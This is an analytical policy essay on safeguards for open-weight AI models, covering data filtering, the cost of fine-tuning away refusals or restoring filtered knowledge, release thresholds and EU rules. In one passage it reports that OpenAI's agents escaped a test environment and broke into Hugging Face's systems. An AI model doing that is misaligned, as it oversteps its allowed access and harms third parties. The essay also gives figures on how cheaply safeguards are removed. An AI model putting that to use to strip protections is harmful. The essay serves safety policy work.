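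Poorly chosen fine-tuning settings are harder for a reader to spot. The effect of fine-tuning depends heavily on these settings, and bad ones make almost any defense look durable. To reduce this problem, Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, searched for the setting that restored the missing ability fastest in each model.

Test scores can also overstate what a model knows. On a widely used test of hazardous biology knowledge, a program that always picks the longest of the four answers gets 46% right. O'Brien and colleagues showed three models only the answer options, without the questions, and all three chose correctly on the same 32% of the items. The researchers dropped those items because a model can get them right without knowing any biology.

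### The Deep Ignorance models

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, pretrained several language models from scratch to see what filtering could do. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which included extra scientific text. The full filter had two stages:

1. A program looked for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from biology papers related to the hazardous topics. It passed every document with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining collection.
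2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and removed those it judged hazardous.

The keyword list caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were relevant. The classifier was meant to identify the harmless ones so they could be kept. A stricter version of the filter skipped the classifier and deleted everything the list flagged.

The two-stage filter used 2.6 × 10^20 operations and training a model used 3.1 × 10^22, so filtering added 0.83% to the training compute. About 70% of the filtering compute went into building the filter, which a developer has to do only once. Filtering should therefore add a smaller percentage for a larger model.

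The table gives scores in percent. On both biology tests, guessing would get 25%.

| Training data | Biology, choosing among four options | Biology, options not shown together | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Keyword list only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Keyword list, then classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

When the models could not compare the answer options, filtering reduced their scores on hazardous knowledge to the level of guessing. They did better on the ordinary multiple-choice version, perhaps because the wording of the answers still gave some clues. Ordinary abilities hardly changed. The higher average in the last row comes mostly from a single reading test, so it is not good evidence that filtering improves a model.

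These models were weak even for their size, and they had not been trained as chatbots. The unfiltered one scored 53% on the full biology test, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 72%.

### Ten thousand steps

In tests, the filtered models substantially resisted fine-tuning of up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of relevant biology text. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times what the best post-training defenses withstood.

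Circuit breaking quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the protected model on harmless, unrelated text, but the filtered models gained no hazardous knowledge from it. Fine-tuning a model for harmless purposes may therefore weaken its refusals, but it is unlikely to teach the model virology.

The researchers also tried adding documents with false information about the hazardous topics, hoping this would make the model harder to retrain than leaving the topics out. It had no clear benefit, and it raised the biology scores on some tests.

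### When the information is in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at using text in the prompt, so the two defenses complement each other, but no combination of them worked when the researchers both supplied the abstract and fine-tuned the model.

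This matters because many people now run models with a search tool. In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, browsing raised the biology scores more than the added training did. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search can find the information, a person could find it without the model, which limits how much the model adds. That is only partly reassuring. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than novices at searching for technical answers, and the same may be true of models. If so, a model trained without the information would still be less dangerous, even with a search tool, than one trained on it, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

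### Results from 2026

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared deleting whole documents with hiding only the medical words and phrases inside them. A model can learn a surprising amount from scattered fragments. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, learned basic French from phrases quoted in English web pages.

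Their largest model, trained with medical words hidden, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they deleted whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size.

Restoring the knowledge does not necessarily take 7,000 times as much training. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical text until they matched an unfiltered one. The model trained with hidden words needed 13 times as many tokens as a model that had gone through RMU, but the model trained with deleted documents needed only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering. Part of the difference may come from measuring at full recovery. The RMU model recovered much of its ability almost at once, so a comparison at partial recovery would probably have favored filtering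 more.

In November, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reported a way to strengthen filtering. While pretraining a model on filtered data, Glarou and Jaggi repeatedly trained it to be worse at predicting medical text. At 1 billion parameters, restoring the model's medical knowledge then took more than 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone.

The evidence from biology models is less encouraging. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Filtering worked, and worked better in larger models. When model size increased from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered model improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered one at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99%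 as much for other proteins.

Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored nearly everything and cost $47 to $79 in the most expensive case. Recovery took about 0.3 to 0.4 × 10^18 operations for a model with 150 million parameters and 14 to 24 × 10^18 for one with 3 billion, so a 20-fold increase in size raised the compute required at least 30-fold.

None of these 2026 experiments used a model as large as the 6.9-billion-parameter ones in *Deep Ignorance*, and the leading open-weight models are at least a hundred times larger than those. The trend with model size favors filtering, but larger models also learn more from each example. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger models would therefore need a more thorough filter. For example, a keyword list that misses 2% of relevant documents might be enough for a small model but let too much through for a large one.

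### What filtering can remove

Outside these experiments, filtering has had mixed results. OpenAI filtered the training data of gpt-oss, with little visible effect on the model's biology scores. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that the details of a filter matter, but developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to tell which details. Casper and colleagues also report that filtering seems to give durable protection when it covers a whole field of science, and to fail for narrower topics. This may be because a model that knows the rest of a field needs few examples to learn the missing topic.

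Filtering has also done poorly at preventing tendencies such as writing abuse or complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered out toxic and harmful text. It resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than its unfiltered counterpart and was more vulnerable to some prompts. They suggest that filtering works on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. An insult requires no such facts, and a model can compose one from words that appear in harmless text. By the same reasoning, filtering would do little to stop a model from encouraging a user to commit violence.

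A filtered model therefore still needs to learn to refuse, and some researchers have worried that it could not recognize what it should refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions. The model trained with medical words hidden refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary requests more often. The model trained with documents deleted refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Hiding words appears to be better for refusals as well as durability, though it requires a classifier that can label every word in the training data.

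Cyber skill is a poor fit for filtering. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question, because attack and defense draw on the same abilities. Even if a developer deleted published exploits and hacking guides, a model would still learn most of what hacking requires from ordinary programming, such as reading unfamiliar code, working out why it fails, using a command line and keeping at a problem. Broader filtering could also weaken the model at software engineering, which is much of what customers pay for, just as filtering medical words slightly weakened Rathi and Radford's models in the neighboring subject of biology.

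Models can also learn cyber skills through practice as well as from text. A pretraining filter would not have removed what GLM-5.3 learned by practicing cyber tasks in post-training, and an outsider with enough compute could run similar training on any capable coding model.

### The price of recovery

At similar model sizes, restoring filtered knowledge costs about a hundred times as much as removing refusals. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one fine-tuning run as long as those in *Deep Ignorance*, at 305 million tokens, would cost about $50. They treat that as enough to restore the lost ability, but *Deep Ignorance* presents it as an amount its models resisted, so full recovery may cost more.

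| What is restored | Model | Processor time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests (*Badllama 3*) | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 5 minutes | under $0.50 |
| Compliance with harmful requests (Anthropic) | GLM-5.3 | about 2,200 hours | about $4,400 |
| Filtered biology knowledge (estimate by Maiwald and colleagues) | *Deep Ignorance*, 6.9 billion parameters | about 10 hours | about $50 |
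| Filtered knowledge of viral proteins (Maiwald and colleagues) | protein model, 3 billion parameters | 12 to 20 hours | $47 to $79 |

A fine-tuning cost of $50 would deter almost nobody. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run thousands more at little extra cost.

For a larger model, the price depends on how many tokens it needs. Fine-tuning compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so 305 million tokens would cost about $5,000 on a model a hundred times as large, close to what Anthropic paid to remove GLM-5.3's refusals. If the larger model also needed a hundred times as many tokens, the price would be about $500,000. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more tokens. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute, but those models had also been pretrained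 with much more compute, so the absolute amount needed could still have risen. Neither study comes close to establishing the price for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

Suitable training text may be the greater expense. O'Brien and colleagues note that the harmless stand-in material and tests they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make. They guess that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. Dangerous material should be harder to assemble than the stand-in. But the difficulty depends on the subject. Most of the protein sequences Maiwald and colleagues needed were already public.

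Even a high price protects only until somebody pays it and publishes the restored weights.

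## Release thresholds for models that others can modify

No safeguard built into a model's weights has yet proved hard enough to remove, so much of the protection has to come from deciding whether to publish the weights. A release threshold is the level of capability or risk above which a developer or regulator believes weights should stay private. Thresholds written for closed models usually assume that the developer can monitor users, block them and withdraw the model.

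Concordia AI and Z.ai published a framework in November 2026 that adapts such thresholds to models that anyone can modify. In it, Tse and colleagues write that nobody had yet set out thresholds specifically for open-weight models. The framework covers only misuse and accidents, and only for models near the frontier in some risky area. It leaves out loss of control because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes that risk worse.

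### Four dimensions and three zones

The framework judges a release on four dimensions:

- Deployment environment is where people run the model and under what rules and oversight.
- Threat source is who or what could cause harm, including criminals, careless users and faults in the model itself.
- Enabling capability is what the model can do without added safeguards. The abilities that matter most are bottlenecks, without which a particular harm could not happen.
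- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. Better software security raises it, and so does screening of orders by companies that make DNA.

The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much of it society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds what society can absorb, so the same weights could be too dangerous one year and acceptable a few years later if resilience improves. This comparison places the model in one of three zones.

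| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from copies without refusals or with malicious fine-tuning | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for problems |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take further measures | Restrict or stage the release, for example by giving access to vetted researchers first |
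| Red | The model crosses a red line in an area such as biological threats or cyberattacks | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate again |

The yellow zone is the hardest to apply to open weights. A company can restrict a hosted model indefinitely, but a staged release that ends in publication removes the restrictions at the last stage. Staging makes publication safer only if something changes beforehand, such as defenses improving or the developer learning more about the model. Tse and colleagues give GLM-5.3's two weeks with security partners as an example of staged release. They do not say which zone the model was in or what finding would have kept the weights private.

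### Why an open model crosses the threshold sooner

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower measured capability than a closed one:

1. The provider of a closed model can filter requests, monitor use and ban people, which absorbs some of the risk.
2. Publishing the weights removes those controls and lets more people modify the model, so the deployment environment and the threat sources both get worse.
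3. Resilience stays the same, at least at first.
4. Less capability is therefore enough to exceed what society can absorb.

They also want developers to measure capability by what a well-resourced actor could get out of the weights through fine-tuning, rather than by how the released version behaves. Combining this with a lower threshold risks counting the same danger twice. If the test already covers the worst modified copy, the possibility of modification is no longer a reason to lower the threshold. The lack of monitoring, the larger number of users and the impossibility of recall are still reasons to lower it.

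The framework gives no numbers. It recommends a "holistic judgment" over all four dimensions, but does not specify how much lower the threshold should be for open-weight models, how to weigh resilience against capability, or how hard a developer should try in a worst-case test. Two developers could apply it in good faith to the same model and reach opposite decisions. Tse and colleagues accept this because they expect people with different risk tolerances to disagree.

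A release threshold without numbers is defensible, because nobody knows how to convert a benchmark score into expected harm, and developers could tune a model to score just below a published limit. But it also gives a developer that wants to publish for commercial reasons a lot of room to decide that its model qualifies.

### A worked threshold rule

A simple rule makes the argument easier to test. Publish the weights only if

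K + G + M < L,

where K is the model's dangerous capability with its refusals removed, G is the gain expected from later post-training by other people, M is a margin for error, and L is the tolerable level. The numbers below are invented and use a scale from 0 to 100.

| Case | K | G | M | Total | L | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, weights published | 55 | 10 | 10 | 75 | 80 | yes |
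| Model B, weights published | 65 | 10 | 10 | 85 | 80 | no |
| Model B, hosted by its developer | 65 | 3 | 5 | 73 | 80 | yes |
| Model B, published, tested with refusals on | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 80 | yes, wrongly |
| Model B, published after defenses improve | 65 | 10 | 10 | 85 | 90 | yes |

Model B passes as a hosted model but fails as an open one, although its capability is the same. The developer of a hosted model decides who may fine-tune it, which lowers G, and can withdraw the model to correct a mistake, which lowers M. The highest acceptable K is L − G − M, which is 72 for the hosted model and 60 for the open one. The difference illustrates the framework's claim that open models need lower thresholds.

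Counting refusals as protection reverses the answer. Model B scores only 10 with its refusals on because it declines most of the questions, so it looks much safer than Model A. Removing refusals takes some money and skill, but that justifies little credit once somebody uploads a modified copy, which took only days for GLM-5.3.

Better defenses raise L, but publication is permanent, so the rule must also hold on every later date. Suppose L rises by one point a month as companies fix their software, while G rises by half a point a month as post-training methods improve. Model B starts five points over the limit and the gap closes by half a point a month, so its developer would have to wait more than ten months. If G rose faster than L, waiting would widen the gap.

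Publishing a model can improve defenses by giving it to small security teams that could not otherwise use it. If this added six points to L, Model B would pass at once, with 85 against 86. But attackers would get the model on the same day, and fixes take time to reach users, so the benefit could arrive later than the risk.

G is especially hard to estimate because gains from further training vary widely. Added biology training raised gpt-oss's scores by about 2 points on average, but two months of Z.ai's post-training raised the GLM model's ExploitBench score by 30. Simple addition also misses sudden changes in what a model can do. If a model can do every step of an attack but one, a small gain on that step may matter more than a large gain elsewhere.

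### The EU rule on modified models

The European Union's AI Act has a rule for people who modify a model. Under the Act, the company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market is the model's "provider". Providers must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model poses "systemic risk", they must also notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

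The Act does not specify when somebody who modifies another company's model becomes a provider. In its guidelines on these duties, the European Commission (2025) says this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original model. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 operations when that model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 when it does not.

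A modifier who meets the test has to document only the modification, including any new training data. If the original model poses systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier also takes on the safety duties.

The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot foresee how such a large modification would change the risk. This suggests that the provider should plan for smaller ones. But *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who is responsible when a modification is too small to meet the test.

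Like the worked rule, the EU's approach does not count refusals as protection, since a provider cannot avoid the systemic-risk class by citing its safeguards. But the class covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and the Commission expects that level to rise. A model could therefore leave the class without becoming any less dangerous, whereas L changes only when society's ability to cope changes.

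These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can demand information and access to a model, require measures to reduce risk, fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and have a model withdrawn or recalled. The Commission prefers to start with technical talks. A recall could stop a company from distributing its weights but could not retrieve copies people already have.

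By November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

The one-third test is not binding law. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. Experts and national governments have urged the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold, which dates from 2023. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to doing so by April.

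### Which kinds of post-training could reach the test

The Commission estimates training compute as C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. GLM-5.3, for example, has 753 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for each token, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. For such models, counting only the active parameters in P gives a better estimate.

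Fine-tuning a model with 32 billion active parameters on 1 billion tokens takes

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^9) ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 operations.

A third of 10^25 is about 3.3 × 10^24, so this run uses roughly 1/17,000 of the limit.

That fixed limit applies only when the original compute is unknown and the original model poses systemic risk. When the compute is known, P cancels out, so the modifier would have to train on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer to cross the threshold. For a model pretrained on 20 trillion tokens, that is nearly 7 trillion.

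The test can be much stricter when a modifier doesn't know the original compute. Pretraining the same 32-billion-active model on 20 trillion tokens would take about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, which is too little for the presumption of systemic risk, so the modifier's limit would be a third of that, or 1.3 × 10^24. If the modifier could not estimate the original compute, the limit would instead be a third of 10^23, almost 40 times lower. Developers who keep their training figures secret could therefore create legal duties for people who build on their models.

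Removing refusals takes far less compute than the limit for a systemic-risk model, which is a third of 10^25 operations. Anthropic's 2,200 processor-hours on GLM-5.3 would amount to about 3 × 10^21 operations, or about a thousandth of the limit, assuming H100 processors at 40% of their peak speed. Small adapters, distillation on a few thousand examples and short reinforcement learning runs on large models also fall far below the limit.

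INTELLECT-3 comes closer to passing the one-third test. If its 512 processors ran for two months at the same efficiency, they performed about 10^24 operations. But unless a model poses systemic risk, the Commission counts only the compute that directly updates the weights. About three quarters of the processors were generating attempts, so the rest would account for about 2.7 × 10^23 operations, including preliminary experiments that may not count. That would pass the test only if the original model had taken less than about 8 × 10^23 operations.

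For a systemic-risk model, the count also includes compute used to generate private training data, even data the developer later discards. Compute used to generate attempts in reinforcement learning would presumably qualify. Long reinforcement learning runs are therefore one of the few kinds of post-training that could reach the one-third limit, along with continued pretraining on trillions of tokens. Cursor used both for Composer 2 and spent about three times the base model's compute, or nine times the limit.

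Distillation and merging fit the test less well. The compute used to train a teacher model does not count, so a student model can gain a great deal from a strong teacher while adding little to the measured total. For a merged model, the Commission includes the compute used to train the combined weights. Read literally, this could attribute an enormous amount of compute to a hobbyist who only averaged two files. The guidelines also do not explain how to count the compute for a base model that both parents share.

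Gomes calls the result a regulatory blind spot, because the modifications that matter most for safety need almost no compute. Gomes is right about the one-third compute test, although the underlying criterion covers any significant change in systemic risk. The Commission could argue that removing refusals meets that criterion regardless of compute, but its FAQ describes the compute test as the specific condition.

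A lower threshold might not help much. It would impose duties on thousands of people who fine-tune models for harmless purposes, while a criminal could avoid those duties by keeping a modified copy private and never putting it on the market. The Commission set a high threshold to protect ordinary developers, and expects more modifiers to reach it as they use more compute. For modifications that use little compute, the main point of control is therefore the original developer's decision to publish.

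### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing tools make possible. Tse and colleagues use it to decide how closely to examine a model. They recommend the most intensive evaluation and outside audits for open-weight models that exceed the most capable closed models, standard tests for those that match them, and lighter measures for those well below them.

The principle is most convincing when equally dangerous weights are already public. If the tolerable level of risk is 80 and people can already download a model with a total of 90, withholding one with a total of 83 protects almost nobody. But if the highest existing total is 78, releasing the 83-point model adds only five points and still crosses the limit. Marginal risk shows whether withholding a model would help, but not whether the overall level is acceptable. Tse and colleagues therefore want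 developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

The choice of baseline can matter as much as the principle of marginal risk itself. Tse and colleagues compare open models with proprietary ones as well as with existing tools, but attackers cannot freely use a closed model that refuses them or is available only to vetted customers. GLM-5.3 was roughly level with Claude Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests, so it added little to the capability that already existed, but it added much more to what an ordinary attacker could run without restrictions. A supporter of marginal risk could accept this and keep the principle, as long as the baseline includes only tools that the people of concern can use.

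### Staged access

Developers can share a model without fully publishing it by giving selected researchers access, offering it through an API, or letting approved users download it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety. Developers would have to provide credible evidence that a model's risks can be kept under control before publishing its weights.

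OpenAI uses a form of staged access without publishing weights. Its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a program, expanded in August, that lets defenders use OpenAI's strongest cyber models through security companies' products.

Under staged access, the developer chooses which users to trust, and may favor large organizations over the volunteers who maintain widely used software. Accepting more kinds of applicants can reduce this problem, but vetting gets harder as their number grows. Letting approved users download the weights is riskier than giving them hosted access, because a single leak ends the developer's control over who has the weights. License terms seem to offer little protection, since Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the license prohibited it.

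Supporters can answer that a temporary arrangement is still useful if defenders use the time well. In the worked example, Model B became acceptable after ten months without being changed. By the same argument, a stage should end when defenses reach a stated level, not on a date chosen in advance.

### Restriction at the frontier

A stricter position is that developers should not publish the weights of the most capable models in dangerous areas, at least for now. Özcan and colleagues do not go that far, but they give the main argument for it, which is that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake because nobody can take the weights back. They also point out that one company can publish, often after very little evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous.

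In *The Defender's Window*, published on August 17, 2026, Greg Brockman gave a similar warning but did not ask for a ban. He wrote that an open-weight model due at the end of the month seemed "likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to GLM-5.3 without naming it. OpenAI gives its own cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, but most of Brockman's advice is about resilience. He urges companies to give their security teams AI agents, check systems exposed to the internet first, work through known flaws, and have people review important fixes.

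In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI says AI with strong cyber skills will almost certainly become available worldwide. If so, restricting it can only delay its spread, and the value of that delay depends on how much defenders accomplish in the meantime.

Defenders of open models can point to the incident that prompted Brockman's post. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Brockman admits that the company had underestimated its models. Keeping the weights closed did not prevent the escape or the break-in, but it meant that OpenAI could change how it ran the model afterwards.

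*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, also suggested in August that the alarm might exceed the threat. It cited a July test by the American and British AI institutes, in which the open-weight model Kimi K3 failed to run code of its choice on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models succeeded on an average of 20. The test was good evidence about Kimi K3, but it was out of date within weeks, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which built complete exploits on the same benchmark.

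The case for the benefits of openness has held up better. The newsletter argues that everyone benefits when labs compete and publish weights that people can study, modify and run themselves. Tse and colleagues add independent audits, safety research, private use on local machines, and adaptation to languages that large companies neglect. Supporters of restriction can reply that most of these benefits do not require the most dangerous current model, and that a model from six months earlier would provide many of them. That reply is weaker for security work, because a defender using an older model may miss flaws that an attacker finds with a newer one.

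### US policy

American policy has relied on voluntary measures more than on release thresholds. Özcan and colleagues reported in July 2025 that no enforceable US framework specifically governed the development or release of open-weight models. President Trump had revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of advanced AI to report to the government, and a senior White House adviser had indicated support for American leadership in open-weight AI.

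In 2026, the government has assessed several Chinese open-weight models through CAISI, including GLM-5.3. These assessments give defenders and customers independent information, but CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 twenty days after the weights were published, too late to affect the release.

A US threshold would not have applied to Z.ai or Moonshot, and it could have left American developers at a disadvantage while the same capabilities spread from China. This is a serious objection to the United States acting alone, but a weaker one to an agreement that includes China. The framework shows that at least one leading Chinese developer accepts that some weights should stay private.

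### Whether restriction misses the target

Gomes objects that hosted fine-tuning has the same weakness as open weights, and also argues that restriction may push people toward unmonitored systems and foreign providers, especially in countries that cannot train their own models. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the processors used for AI.

The evidence for this displacement is indirect. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia processors between October 2024 and May 2025, and a survey in which 69% of organizations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both show that people get around restrictions, but neither shows how many would do so if developers stopped publishing frontier weights. Smuggling is also an imperfect comparison, because smugglers can buy processors on the open market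 somewhere but would have to steal an unpublished model.

Hosted fine-tuning is also easier to control, because the company can screen the fine-tuning and the customer never receives a file to pass on. The company's checks can fail, but a failure affects one customer's copy until the company finds it. Gomes's point is still a good argument for requiring these checks, since a provider that sells fine-tuning without them gives up much of the safety advantage of closed weights.

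Gomes would keep weights open and move control to the hardware. Processors would verify what they are running and limit large jobs that lack approval. This would apply to both open and closed models, but it would need cooperation between many countries. Gomes also acknowledges problems with older processors, verification at scale and civil liberties.

A limit on the size of unapproved jobs would also miss the modifications that need the least computing, such as removing a small model's refusals in minutes. To catch jobs that small, the hardware would have to detect the purpose of a training run as well as how much computing it used.
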